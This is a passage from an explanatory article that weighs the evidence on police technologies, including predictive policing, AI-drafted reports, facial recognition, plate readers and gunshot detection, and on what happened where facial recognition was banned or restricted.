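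Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, the company that sold prediction software to police, and three more sat on its advisory board. They disclosed this, and the trial was carefully designed, since the officers could not tell the maps apart. But the headline figure is the most favorable one the data allow.

In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested three ways for police to use crime predictions. They randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. One group carried on as usual without the software. In the other three, officers heard at roll call which three squares the software had picked for that shift. Districts in two of these groups also sent a dedicated car to those squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. The trial covered property crime for three months and then violent crime for three months.

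Property crime in and around the predicted squares was 31 percent lower in the districts with marked cars than in those without the software. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), and the data were consistent with anything from a 73 percent fall to a 78 percent rise. The estimate was this imprecise because police recorded only 68 property crimes in such areas of the five comparison districts over the whole phase, so a 31 percent fall would be about 21 crimes. Property crime was also 40 percent lower in the eight hours after each shift, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.072).

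Even if the 31 percent reduction is real, the software may not have caused it. The districts with marked cars had both the software and a car that did little but patrol the predicted squares, while the comparison districts had neither. Where officers only heard the predictions at roll call, property crime was 11 percent higher than in the comparison districts, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. If the software were banned, police could still send the car to squares that an analyst picked.

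Violent crime was higher in the districts with roll-call briefings or marked cars than in the comparison districts. CrimeSolutions calls the increase in the roll-call districts statistically significant, but Ratcliffe and colleagues report p-values of 0.15 and 0.19, depending on the measure. They had no theory to explain the increase and warned readers not to make much of it.

### AI-drafted police reports

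AI that writes reports is supposed to help indirectly, by giving officers more time on the street. Axon had quoted an officer whose department spent 82 percent less time on reports with Draft One. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the program in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly gave it to 42 patrol officers while 43 carried on as before, and measured how long each of 755 reports took from opening to submission.

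Reports by officers with the program took about 30 minutes less on average, but the margin of error was far larger because a few reports stayed open for a very long time. Analyzing the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of those reports, showed a saving of about 2 percent, with a range from about 20 percent faster to 20 percent slower. That range rules out a saving anywhere near 82 percent, but not a modest one. With the longest 5 percent of reports left out, officers with the program were about three minutes slower, a difference that could also be due to chance. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

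Adams and colleagues suggested that writing the narrative is only part of completing a police report. Officers must also enter every witness, suspect and piece of evidence into separate fields, and many already use templates for common offenses. The AI tool they tested ran on GPT-4. Today's models are much better, but a better draft would not shorten the data entry.

Officers' impressions were unreliable. In a survey after a randomized trial in one department, 48 percent of those who had used the program thought it had saved them time. Departments that ask their officers whether the software works will probably be told that it does.

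The program might still be worth having if the reports were better. In a later experiment, 92 supervisors, who had been approving reports for an average of nearly 22 years, rated 80 reports without knowing which ones AI had helped to write. They approved the two kinds equally often and gave them similar overall scores, but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, went a little too far in concluding that AI is a step backwards in accuracy and usefulness. The supervisors scored six qualities, which makes it more likely that one difference would look significant by chance. All six scores were worse for the AI reports, but they are not independent evidence because the same people gave them.

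Based on these results, a department barred from using AI to draft reports loses few patrol hours, if any. It may also avoid some errors, which matter in court.

*The Paperwork Revolution*, a post on the blog Fluent Nonsense, describes another trial of AI for police, published in *Criminology*. The trial tested software that reviews body-camera audio to check whether officers behave professionally, so even a clear success would provide little evidence about whether AI helps police catch offenders.

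### What the trials leave open

None of these trials tested facial recognition, the tool at the center of the British argument. Rowley and the Home Office support its use with arrest counts and a before-and-after comparison in Croydon, the kind of evidence that made Draft One look good in Fort Collins. A trial would not be hard to design. A force with more suitable sites than camera vans could randomly choose where to send the vans each week, then compare crime and arrests of wanted people at sites with and without them. To test retrospective searches, it could randomly choose which unsolved minor thefts with usable footage to search, then compare how many were solved with and without a search. Some victims would miss out on a search, but many already do because detectives lack the time.

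Most of the trials were also too small to detect effects that would matter in practice. In the invented city with 10,000 thefts a year, full use of the tool cut thefts by 4.8 percent, which meant 480 fewer victims. In Mesa, police recorded about 0.3 car thefts per route during the two weeks of patrol, so even a 20 percent fall across some 40 routes would have meant only two or three fewer thefts. No trial of that size could detect a 4.8 percent change. The results are therefore good evidence against claims of large effects, such as 82 percent, but weak evidence against claims of modest ones.

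Researchers also gave police a new tool for a few weeks or months, whereas a ban takes away a tool that police may have relied on for years, and the two effects may differ in size. A department that has used prediction software for a decade may have let its crime analysts go, and would then do worse without the software than it did before buying it. But officers who have worked an area for years may hardly need the software's map, like those in Shreveport who already knew the hot spots. The Los Angeles trial comes closest to testing a withdrawal, since officers lost the program's map on randomly chosen days, but an analyst always provided a replacement.

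## Comparisons of places that did and did not adopt the technology

The randomized trials of police technology did not cover facial recognition or fixed plate readers, now the two most debated tools. Most of the evidence on these comes from comparing places that bought a tool with places that did not.

### Difference-in-differences

Crime rises and falls for many reasons besides police technology. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*, a sample of large American cities recorded 45 percent fewer residential burglaries in 2025 than in 2019, but 9 percent more car thefts. A before-and-after comparison over that period could have made burglary prediction software look effective and plate readers look ineffective, whatever effect either tool had. The council, an American research organization, warned readers not to treat the trends as evidence for or against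 any policy.

Difference-in-differences removes general trends of this kind. Researchers compare the change in places that adopted something with the change in places that did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one city puts up plate readers and another does not:

| Car thefts a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| City with plate readers | 1,000 | 850 |
| City without them | 900 | 800 |

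Thefts fell by 150 in the city with the cameras. They also fell by 100 in the other city, where cameras cannot have been the reason, so the cameras get credit only for the remaining 50:

(850 − 1,000) − (800 − 900) = −50

The two cities can have different amounts of crime, but the calculation assumes that without cameras, thefts in the first city would have changed as they did in the second. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether crime followed parallel trends in the two cities before the first one installed cameras.

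That check can't detect the effect of something else that starts at the same time as the tool, and cities often buy technology during a wider push against crime. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car theft and property crime fell after police expanded a network of fixed plate readers. But the city launched a separate crime-fighting program in the month the cameras went live, according to *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. The foundation found a similar problem in a study of Charlotte, North Carolina. Police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras, but chance could explain the gain once the researchers allowed for differences between the cases. The researchers also couldn't separate the cameras' effect from that of a real-time crime center and a large network of ordinary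 surveillance cameras.

The timing of a purchase can bias a comparison in either direction. A tool looks better than it is when police buy it after one unusually bad year. If they buy it because crime has been rising for years, crime may keep rising and hide a real benefit.

### Facial recognition in American cities

The main evidence that facial recognition lowers crime comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025). Thaddeus Johnson, a former police officer who teaches criminology at Georgia State University, and colleagues followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020, as police forces introduced the technology in different years. They concluded that it reduced homicide and felony violence without widening racial gaps in arrests for violent offenses. Cities that adopted it earlier saw larger reductions. The abstract doesn't give the size of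 any of these reductions.

The team's check for parallel trends supported the result, but adoption dates don't measure how much police use the technology. Detroit police have had facial recognition since 2017, so a study based on adoption dates would count the city as an adopter from then on. *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that officers used it only nine times in 2025, after a legal settlement led to stricter rules. That was 91 percent less than in 2023, which implies about 100 uses that year. Detroit records thousands of violent crimes a year. Even if all 100 searches had each led to an arrest that police would otherwise have missed, the effect on violence would have been hard to detect.

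Some cities surely searched far more often than Detroit and may have gained more. A comparison based on adoption dates averages the heavy users with departments that hardly used the software, so it provides little evidence of what a rule that reduces use would do.

The software also changed over those 24 years. Early systems worked best on posed, well-lit pictures such as mugshots and did badly on ordinary security footage. Accuracy improved greatly in the 2010s, when developers switched to deep neural networks. It is therefore odd that the cities that started with the worst software saw the largest falls in violence. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the benefits grow with time, perhaps as officers learn to use the tool. Alternatively, departments with the money and ambition to buy facial recognition early may also have been trying other things that reduced violence.

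The usual regressions can also understate the benefit of facial recognition when cities adopt it at different times, because they partly compare new adopters with cities that already have it. If the benefit grows over the years, violence in those comparison cities is still falling because of the technology, so the new adopters look worse than they should.

An earlier study by the same team had less encouraging results. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,136 American cities in 2016. With only one year of data, the team couldn't measure change. They estimated how likely each city's police were to use facial recognition, based on the city's characteristics, and used those estimates to make the cities with and without it comparable. In cities where police used it, arrest rates were higher for Black people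 and lower for white people. Most of the difference was in arrests of adults.

Adjusting for known characteristics can't remove differences that nobody measured. Cities with wide racial gaps in arrests may have been more likely to buy the software, and a comparison within one year can't rule that out. The two studies are also compatible, because the later one found no wider gap in arrests for violent offenses, while the earlier one covered arrests in general. Facial recognition may therefore widen the gap mainly through arrests for theft and minor offenses.

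Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson have described facial recognition in quite different tones. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, they called its widespread adoption "a grave threat" to the constitutional protection against unlawful searches. In a later op-ed, which the research blog beSpacific reposted, they wrote that "when applied responsibly, facial recognition saves lives", and that the real problem is how police use it. Their 268-city study cannot by itself show that responsible use matters, because it compared cities by when they introduced the technology and not by how carefully they ran it. But the team that has published the best evidence for facial recognition does not treat rules as helping criminals, and in the 2022 study they recommended policies and supervision that guide officers' discretion and sometimes restrict it.

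### Fixed license plate readers

The evidence is stronger for fixed plate readers. In August 2026 the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both former police officers, described a new working paper in City Journal. Adams had also led the trial of AI-drafted police reports in New Hampshire. They obtained records from one large vendor showing the month in which each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera, and combined these with the monthly crime figures that the agencies send to the FBI. About 1,800 agencies serving populations in the same range formed the comparison group. (The Reason Foundation gives the number of comparison jurisdictions as 3,108, perhaps because it counts agencies outside that range.)

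In the year after the cameras went live, car theft fell by about 11 percent relative to the comparison agencies and stayed lower through the end of the year. The effect of publicity about the cameras would probably have worn off sooner. Other property crime did not fall significantly, which is evidence against a general drop in crime as the cause. But a police force that sets out to stop car theft might buy cameras, assign more detectives and tell residents to lock their doors within the same few months. The extra detectives and warnings would also lower car theft without lowering burglary.

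The arrest figures suggest that this happened in some places. Arrests for car theft rose by about 16 percent, but the rise began in the few months before departments switched on the cameras. Mourtgos and Adams explain that departments often buy cameras as part of a broader campaign, and they don't credit all of the increase to the cameras. The same caution should apply to the fall in thefts.

The number of extra arrests is also small. Police cleared only 8.2 percent of reported car thefts by arrest in 2023, so an agency with 1,000 thefts would clear about 82. A 16 percent increase adds 13 arrests, while the estimated effect on crime is 110 fewer thefts. Locking up the people arrested could explain the whole drop only if each of the 13 would otherwise have stolen more than eight cars that year. Some thieves do steal that many, but more likely a good part of the drop came from deterrence, the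 rest of the campaign, or both.

The vendor was Flock Safety, which sells cameras to thousands of American communities. Flock states in *Independent Study* (2026) that it supplied the installation data but did not pay for the research or influence its findings. It also reports that most of the effect came from jurisdictions with the heaviest car theft before the cameras arrived. This may be because cameras help most where the problem is worst, as Flock concludes, but places with unusually high theft also tend to improve on their own, and car theft surged nationally after 2019, when many of these agencies were buying cameras.

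The estimate could also be biased in the opposite direction, because the records came from one vendor and some comparison agencies may have had plate readers from another company or readers mounted on patrol cars. The National Policing Institute cites an estimate that about 66 percent of agencies with more than 100 officers had readers of some kind by 2016. If many of the comparison agencies had them, the true effect of having cameras is larger than 11 percent.

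Police did not recover a larger share of stolen cars, but the typical recovered car came back about six hours sooner. Mourtgos and Adams explain why a camera network might make so little difference. For the cameras to help, a stolen car has to pass a working one with its plate readable and already on the list of wanted vehicles, and an officer has to be free to respond. Most recovered cars turn up because the owner finds them or because the thief has crashed or abandoned them.

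Flock reports that in a survey of nearly 700 agencies, more than 40 percent of its customers said the technology had been involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. That figure is consistent with the result above if the cameras often spot cars that someone would have found anyway.

Even with these doubts, the 11 percent estimate is the clearest sign so far that restricting a police tool could lead to more crime. If it is right, and if removing the cameras undoes their effect, a town with 890 car thefts a year would go back to 1,000 after taking its cameras down. Rules that keep the cameras but limit how long police may store readings, or who may search them, would probably increase crime less. Matches with the list of stolen cars happen within seconds, so a storage limit would not affect them and would mainly affect detectives who search old readings. Mourtgos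 and Adams favor outside audits and limits on storage and searches, partly because some officers have used the data to stalk people.

### Gunshot detection in Chicago

Chicago built one of the largest gunshot detection networks in the world, using a system called ShotSpotter. The network grew in eleven phases, from about three square miles in September 2012 to 136 square miles by May 2018. The city ended the contract in 2024. Eric Piza, a criminologist who helped evaluate the network, summarized the findings in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*.

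The phased installation let the researchers compare districts that already had microphones with districts still waiting for them. They weighted the waiting districts so that, as a group, these resembled the covered ones in earlier shootings, other crime, poverty, surveillance cameras and arrests. Then they compared the changes in the two groups, as in the example of the two cities.

Police recovered about 11 percent more guns in the covered districts, though this may be partly due to squads they sent to the same districts to look for guns. Fatal shootings, other shootings, other gun crimes and residents' calls about gunfire did not change significantly, and police did not solve a larger share of gun crimes. Relative to the comparison districts, nonfatal shootings fell in one phase and rose in three, which is roughly what one would expect if the system had no effect and other factors caused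 the changes.

The study could have missed a modest benefit. During the expansion Chicago had about 45 fatal shootings a month, fewer than two per district, so a fall of 5 or 10 percent would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Nonfatal shootings, which were about nine times as common, provide a better test, and they showed no overall fall either.

The same research team ran a similar study in Kansas City, Missouri, where microphone alerts came a median of 93 seconds before the first emergency call. Officers stopped closer to the gunfire and collected more ballistic evidence, but crimes with a confirmed victim did not fall, and police did not solve more of them. Officers were also over 15 percent more likely to conclude on arrival that there was no incident, possibly because the system sometimes mistakes other loud noises for gunshots.

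A 93-second lead matters less if the shooter has already left. The microphones also give shooters little reason to hold back, since police usually keep the microphones' locations secret. In a separate study of Chicago, Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that after the system arrived, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to reports of shots, and officers took nearly two minutes longer to arrive. This is consistent with the alerts taking up officers' time.

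Evaluations in two other cities had better results, finding a 24 percent fall in violent gun crime in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and a 46 percent fall in gun assaults in Cincinnati. Both systems covered much smaller areas than Chicago's, so microphones may do more good in a few places with frequent gunfire than across most of a city. The evidence from Chicago suggests that police there would have recovered fewer guns and shell casings under a ban, but it gives little reason to expect more shootings.

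### The Croydon cameras

The Metropolitan Police mounted live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of Croydon's high street for a six-month pilot. The Home Office cited a 10.5 percent fall in crime, but that figure covers only the area with cameras, and a comparison also needs the change in a similar area without them. Offenses against women and girls fell by 21 percent, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, but the force gave no comparison figure for that either.

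If crime in a comparable town center fell by 8 percent over the same period, the reduction attributed to Croydon's cameras would be about 2.5 percentage points. If crime there rose by 2 percent, it would be 12.5 points. Everything the Met released is compatible with either case.

The cameras ran only when officers were on the street to respond. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the pilot's 173 arrests would have taken about 100 hours of operation in six months, or a little over 2 percent of the time. Such brief use could still reduce crime if offenders didn't know when the cameras were on, or if some of the people arrested would otherwise have committed many more offenses. The brief use could also mean that most of the fall in crime had other causes.

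Several other causes are plausible. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and unusually high crime often falls on its own. Every operation brought specialist officers and neighborhood teams to the high street, and their presence may deter offenders even without a camera. In the same winter, police forces across the country increased patrols in a national campaign called Winter of Action. In October 2025, the month the pilot began, the Met also started searching security footage for the faces of repeat offenders in London's hotspots. The College of Policing, which sets standards for British police, lists that project as "Untested" in *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* (2026).

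The year before the pilot is also a poor baseline, because Croydon already had live facial recognition from camera vans. The Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* reports 249 arrests there since the start of 2024. More than 100 came from the pilot's first three months, which leaves up to about 150 from earlier van operations. The 10.5 percent figure therefore compares lamppost cameras with vans, and it understates the technology's total effect if the vans had already reduced crime.

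According to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, the Sussex police and crime commissioner reported that crime fell nearly 10 percent in areas where police had used live facial recognition. Sussex police had used a van only eight times by then and received 61 alerts. A fall similar to London's, with much lighter use, suggests that something other than the cameras was lowering crime in both places, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of crime.

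The trade magazine Police Professional, in *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026), noted that the Met had offered no evidence linking the fall to the cameras, but a writer in The Spectator Australia thought the cameras' deterrent effect probably explained it. The Met had promised in January to evaluate the pilot. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cited the pilot's success as the force prepared to put static cameras across the West End and Soho.

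Rowley has also partly credited facial recognition for London's low murder rate in 2025, when the city had 97 murders, its fewest per person on record. But homicide has fallen in large American cities too, and their police use very different tools, so London's low rate is weak evidence for the effect of any one tool.

### What the Met's arrest figures show

The arrest figures are more informative than the crime figures, because police can trace an arrest to a particular alert. About 470,000 people walked past the Croydon cameras, and the system produced one false alert. One woman had been at large for more than 20 years, so officers would probably not have found her the following week without the cameras.

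Most people whom live facial recognition catches are already known to the authorities. It led to 962 arrests in London in the year to September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The courts wanted 549 of those people and the Met wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. When the courts want someone, police have usually already identified a suspect, so the arrest may not raise the clearance rate. It can still bring a dangerous person to trial or back to prison.

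Of the 249 people arrested in Croydon since the start of 2024, police had charged or cautioned 193 (78 percent) by January 2026. A caution is a formal warning that an offender accepts instead of going to court. It is unknown how many of these 249 people police would have caught by other means, or how much later.

The number of arrests also depends on where police put the cameras. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records five operations in Manchester city center between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. Together they lasted about 22 hours, scanned about 114,000 faces and produced 55 alerts and 14 arrests. Police made one arrest every 96 minutes, compared with one every 35 minutes in Croydon. A four-hour operation in a smaller shopping area, Pendleton Precinct, produced no alerts. A limit on where police may use the cameras could therefore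 prevent very few arrests or a great many, depending on the places it rules out. The government's plan to allow them only where officers believe wanted people could be present might mostly exclude sites like Pendleton.

### Narrow products and lower crime

Mourtgos and Adams point out that sensors reliably deliver "the narrow thing they produce", such as faster alerts or more evidence, but often not the broader results that cities want. Gunshot detection helped police recover more guns but did not reduce shootings. Plate readers on patrol cars in Arizona found more stolen cars without reducing theft.

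A sensor improves only one step between a crime and a conviction. If a police force lacks detectives, most of the extra shell casings it collects will stay in storage. Police Chief Magazine's *Research in Brief* makes a similar point about plate readers, whose results probably depend on how many there are, whether they are fixed or mobile, and how officers use them.

Fixed plate readers come closest to being an exception to this pattern, perhaps because car theft suits them unusually well. A stolen car has to use the roads, it carries a number that a computer can read, and its owner usually reports it quickly. Few other crimes have these features, so an 11 percent fall in car theft is a poor guide to the cameras' effect on assault or burglary. Mourtgos and Adams did not examine violent crime.

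The pattern matters for restrictions because police chiefs usually defend a tool by citing its direct results, such as arrests. A ban on live facial recognition would almost certainly mean fewer or later arrests of wanted people in London, but the Croydon figures can't show whether Londoners would suffer more crime as a result.

Like the randomized trials, studies of adoption measure what happens when police gain a tool, not when they lose one. Agencies also chose whether to buy cameras, and many that did had a serious problem with car theft and a plan for using the cameras. Taliaferro (2025), in *Facing the Facts*, instead studied how crime in Massachusetts related to bans on facial recognition.

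## What happened where the technology was restricted or withdrawn

Eight Massachusetts municipalities banned police use of facial recognition between June 2019 and December 2021, more than in any other state. They include Boston, Worcester and Springfield, the state's three largest cities. Taliaferro, then an economics undergraduate at the University of Virginia, compared crime in these eight with crime in 285 other Massachusetts cities and towns from 2017 to 2023.

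### Crime after the Massachusetts bans

The comparison used difference-in-differences, written as an equation:

crime rate = β0 + β1 × (ban city) + β2 × (after the ban) + β3 × (ban city, after the ban) + time trend + population

Here β1 captures lasting differences between the two groups of towns, and β2 captures the change they shared. That leaves β3, the extra change in places with bans. If bans help offenders, β3 should be above zero. These are the main results, in crimes per month per 100,000 residents:

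| Crime | Average across Massachusetts | Extra change after a ban (β3) | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 27.8 | +4.2 | −0.7 to +9.2 |
| Burglary | 13.3 | −1.9 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Car theft | 8.0 | −0.4 | −1.4 to +0.5 |
| Robbery | 3.3 | 0.0 | −1.1 to +1.0 |
| Aggravated assault | 15.8 | −1.1 | −5.1 to +3.0 |

Every range includes zero. Taliaferro called the rise in property damage significant because the thesis used a threshold of p below 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. It tested twelve categories of crime, and with that threshold about one in twelve would look significant even if bans had no effect. The rise was also only relative, since property damage in the cities with bans fell from 10.1 to 7.2 a month but fell by more elsewhere.

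The results don't show that bans are harmless either. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer robberies to a third more.

Taliaferro also reported less car theft after bans, based on a second analysis of 14 American cities just before and just after the public learned of each ban. Between the day before and the day after, car thefts fell by about 0.5 per 100,000 residents, roughly half the daily average. It is hard to believe that a ban would have such a large effect so quickly. When the analysis covered 30 days on each side, car theft rose slightly, and chance could explain that too. The thesis also dates several bans differently in its two analyses, Springfield's by almost a year, which is a serious problem when comparing one day with the next.

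One result from the same analysis does support the police. In the 30 days after a ban, robberies ran about 0.09 per 100,000 residents a day higher than in the 30 days before, a rise of nearly 30 percent (p < 0.01). But the analysis had no comparison cities, and several of the bans came in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic was changing crime everywhere. A different version of the Massachusetts analysis, built for policies that start at different times, gave the opposite result, with robbery falling by 3.3 a month per 100,000 residents after bans (p < 0.01). Since the state average was 3.3, this would mean robbery had almost disappeared. Neither result deserves much trust, because they contradict each other and both are statistically significant.

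The underlying data also look odd. Before their bans, the eight cities supposedly had 10.1 cases of property damage a month per 100,000 residents, about a third of the state average, even though they include the state's three largest cities. The thesis's dataset has a zero wherever the source database showed no crimes of a given type, so months in which a department failed to report may be counted as months without crime.

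The comparison towns, which had no bans of their own, also faced some restrictions for part of the period, because Massachusetts passed a statewide law in late 2020 that limited police use of facial recognition. This would make the effect of a ban look smaller than it was. Displacement would make it look larger, as Taliaferro pointed out. If some offenders moved from towns without bans to towns with them, crime would fall in the first group and rise in the second, and the comparison would count the same move twice.

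### Clearance rates after full bans

Crime counts may also be a poor measure of the harm. When Boston banned facial recognition, the city said its police had never used it, but the ACLU obtained records showing that detectives had. A tool can't deter offenders who don't know about it, so a ban may mainly lower the clearance rate.

In a conference paper, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, Kim and Joo (2025) found that clearance rates fell significantly after full bans, by similar amounts for every racial group and for both sexes. This is the best direct evidence that restrictions help offenders. It doesn't conflict with the Massachusetts results, which concern the number of crimes rather than the share cleared.

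The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which matters for judging whether the bans caused it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 5,000 violent crimes a year and solves 2,000 of them, a clearance rate of 40 percent. Its detectives run 100 facial recognition searches a year, about as many as Detroit's did in 2023, and 20 of them lead to arrests that police would not otherwise have made. A ban that stopped every search would lower the clearance rate to 39.6 percent, a change much smaller than the usual variation from year to year. If the fall was large enough to detect in a modest number of cities, then either police were using the software far more than Detroit did or something else was lowering the rate.

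The bans coincided with other events that could have affected how many crimes police solved. Minneapolis banned facial recognition in February 2021, less than a year after a police officer there murdered George Floyd. Portland, Oregon, banned it in September 2020, during months of protests against the police. Both forces were losing officers, and a force with fewer detectives solves fewer crimes. Unless the comparison cities lost officers at a similar rate, the comparison would attribute the effect of the shortage to the ban.

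Clearance rates fell evenly across groups, which Kim and Joo took as a challenge to the assumption that the technology is biased. Their reasoning makes some sense, since if detectives had used the software mainly against Black suspects, a ban should have lowered clearance rates most for crimes with Black suspects. But clearance rates are a poor measure of mistakes, because police can also clear a case by arresting the wrong person.

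Research on bans is at an early stage. Besides this conference paper and Taliaferro's thesis, it includes *Facing Facts* (Latkowski, 2024), a Georgetown University thesis on how bans affect policing effectiveness. Conference papers and student theses usually get less scrutiny than articles in the leading journals, and the problems in the Massachusetts thesis are the sort that a second team would find quickly. Its author suggested that police departments could get better evidence from data they already have by comparing individual detectives' casework before and after a ban, especially the casework of those who had used the software most.

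### How much the bans stopped

Many of these bans may have stopped few searches. *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, by The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, examined 17 bans. In six of the cities, officials said police could still get results from other agencies or businesses.

Local restrictions differed on whether police could use other organizations' facial recognition systems or results. Pittsburgh's law exempts software that another government body runs, and a council member who voted for it under protest told colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition". Police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could use results that businesses gave them. In Easthampton, Massachusetts, police could accept results from other agencies but not from businesses. In nearby Northampton, the police chief thought both were allowed, while an ACLU lawyer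 thought neither was, because the law forbids the city to spend even staff time on facial recognition.

Boston, Northampton and Easthampton are three of the eight places in the Massachusetts study. The records that the ACLU obtained show no use of the state's facial recognition database by Northampton, Easthampton, Springfield or Worcester before their bans. Only Brookline, Cambridge and Somerville had both recorded use before their bans and no loophole reported by The Markup. If bans raised burglary by 10 percent in those three cities and changed nothing in the other five, the average effect across all eight would be less than 4 percent, far too small for the study to detect. The mostly null results may therefore be better evidence of how little the bans changed than of whether facial recognition prevents crime.

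San Francisco's ban on facial recognition took effect in July 2019, and the city's police have given an unusually detailed account of breaking it. In a letter to city legislators, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) listed four requests that two officers made to outside agencies while investigating robberies, an assault and a stabbing. None produced a match. In the stabbing case, an officer recognized the suspect about two weeks after the first request, and prosecutors charged him. Two of the requests came before the department's first training on the law, which it held 14 months after the ban took effect. The other two came five months after a bulletin told every officer that such requests were unlawful.

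The true number of searches is probably higher. In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photo of a suspect in a shooting, and a regional intelligence center ran its own facial recognition search and sent back a name. The center's director told The Markup that the center runs such a search whenever it receives an identification request, and that the city's ban does not apply to the center. This case is missing from the letter, perhaps because police had not asked for that kind of search. In July 2024, the local radio station KALW (2024) reported on a lawsuit in which the nonprofit Secure Justice accused the police of using neighboring agencies' facial recognition many times and leaving several instances out of their reports.

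Evasion weakens both sides' arguments about bans. A police force that still gets its searches done elsewhere has lost little ability to catch offenders, so its ban can't have helped offenders much. The ban also can't have provided much of the protection its supporters wanted.

### Detroit after the settlement

Detroit never banned facial recognition, but its police may now use it less than police in some cities with bans. In 2024 the city settled a lawsuit over the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, and new rules followed that August. Police may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition result. They also may not put someone the software suggested in a lineup without independent evidence linking that person to the crime.

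These rules limit what officers can do with a search result, but not how often they can search. Even so, searches fell from 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reported that the police department credited the new rules. The rules can't be the whole explanation, because searches had already slowed before they began. At the 2023 pace, officers would have run about 58 searches by the end of July 2024, before the rules took effect, but they ran only 28 in the whole year. Detectives may have become more cautious as the lawsuits accumulated, or known that new rules were coming.

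Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced an investigative lead. Three of the nine were for murders, three for aggravated assaults and two for robberies. In 2020, 60 percent of 115 searches produced a possible match. At that rate, nine searches would have produced about five possible matches.

The comparison is loose, since a possible match from the software is easier to get than a lead that an analyst has checked. Still, one might have expected stricter rules to raise the success rate by screening out weak searches. Detectives may be saving the software for cases where everything else has failed, and where the only picture of the suspect is often poor.

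The restriction clearly reduced searches, by 91 a year compared with 2023. If 60 percent of those had returned a possible match, detectives now have about 55 fewer names a year to follow up. Some of those names would have been wrong, and detectives would have found some of the right ones anyway. The department says it has no data on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can tell how many cases went unsolved because of the restriction.

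Detroit's homicides fell over the same period, but they also fell in most other large American cities, so the decline is not evidence that the searches were useless. Detroit does show that a department can nearly stop using the tool without a visible rise in homicides. The police stopped paying for their own software in 2022, but they can still ask the Michigan State Police to run searches, which they include in their monthly reports to the city's police oversight board.

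### The reversals in New Orleans and Virginia

By 2022 some places were undoing their bans on facial recognition. The Reuters article *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) attributed the change to rising crime and more lobbying by the software's developers.

New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020, a month after the news site The Lens reported that police were using facial recognition despite years of denials. Police could no longer run or request searches, but investigators could use a match that someone sent them unasked. Over the next year and a half, the police, the mayor and local business groups campaigned to lift the ban. Homicides had risen 67 percent over two years compared with the two years before, and the police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said his officers needed every possible tool.

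The rise in homicides in New Orleans was poor evidence against the city's ban on facial recognition. Part of the rise came before the ban took effect in 2021, and most large American cities had a similar surge, whether or not they restricted the technology. New Orleans also had its smallest police force in decades.

At the council meeting in July 2022, council member Lesli Harris asked the police for evidence that facial recognition worked. Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that Sergeant David Barnes had no information on how often police had used it before the ban or with what result. The local station WWL-TV reported that Ferguson told the council much the same.

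Barnes did offer one case, described in *New Orleans Reverses Facial Recognition Ban Amid Rising Murder Rate*, from the trade magazine Security Sales & Integration. During the ban, investigators had a picture of a suspected serial rapist but identified him only much later, through DNA. This is the best example any police force has given of harm from a ban, because such a suspect may attack again while police look for him. Nobody knows whether a facial recognition search would have found him. The council voted four to two to lift the ban.

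Officers then made 15 requests in nine months, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). One became unnecessary, and the department refused another because the case was identity fraud, which the rules don't cover. The other 13 produced five possible matches. Two were wrong, and a third was of a person who had been elsewhere during the homicide, so police arrested a different man. The last two cases were still open, so police had not arrested anyone the software had matched.

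The numbers did not improve much. *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a federal audit that found only one of 19 requests in 2023 produced a match that helped investigators.

The rules probably explain part of the poor yield, which supporters of the ban saw as proof that they had been right. Investigators first had to exhaust every other method, which left the software with the hardest cases. They also needed a supervisor's permission. A state center then ran the search, and several of its staff had to agree on a match. The process was so slow that investigators told the auditors they were reluctant to try again.

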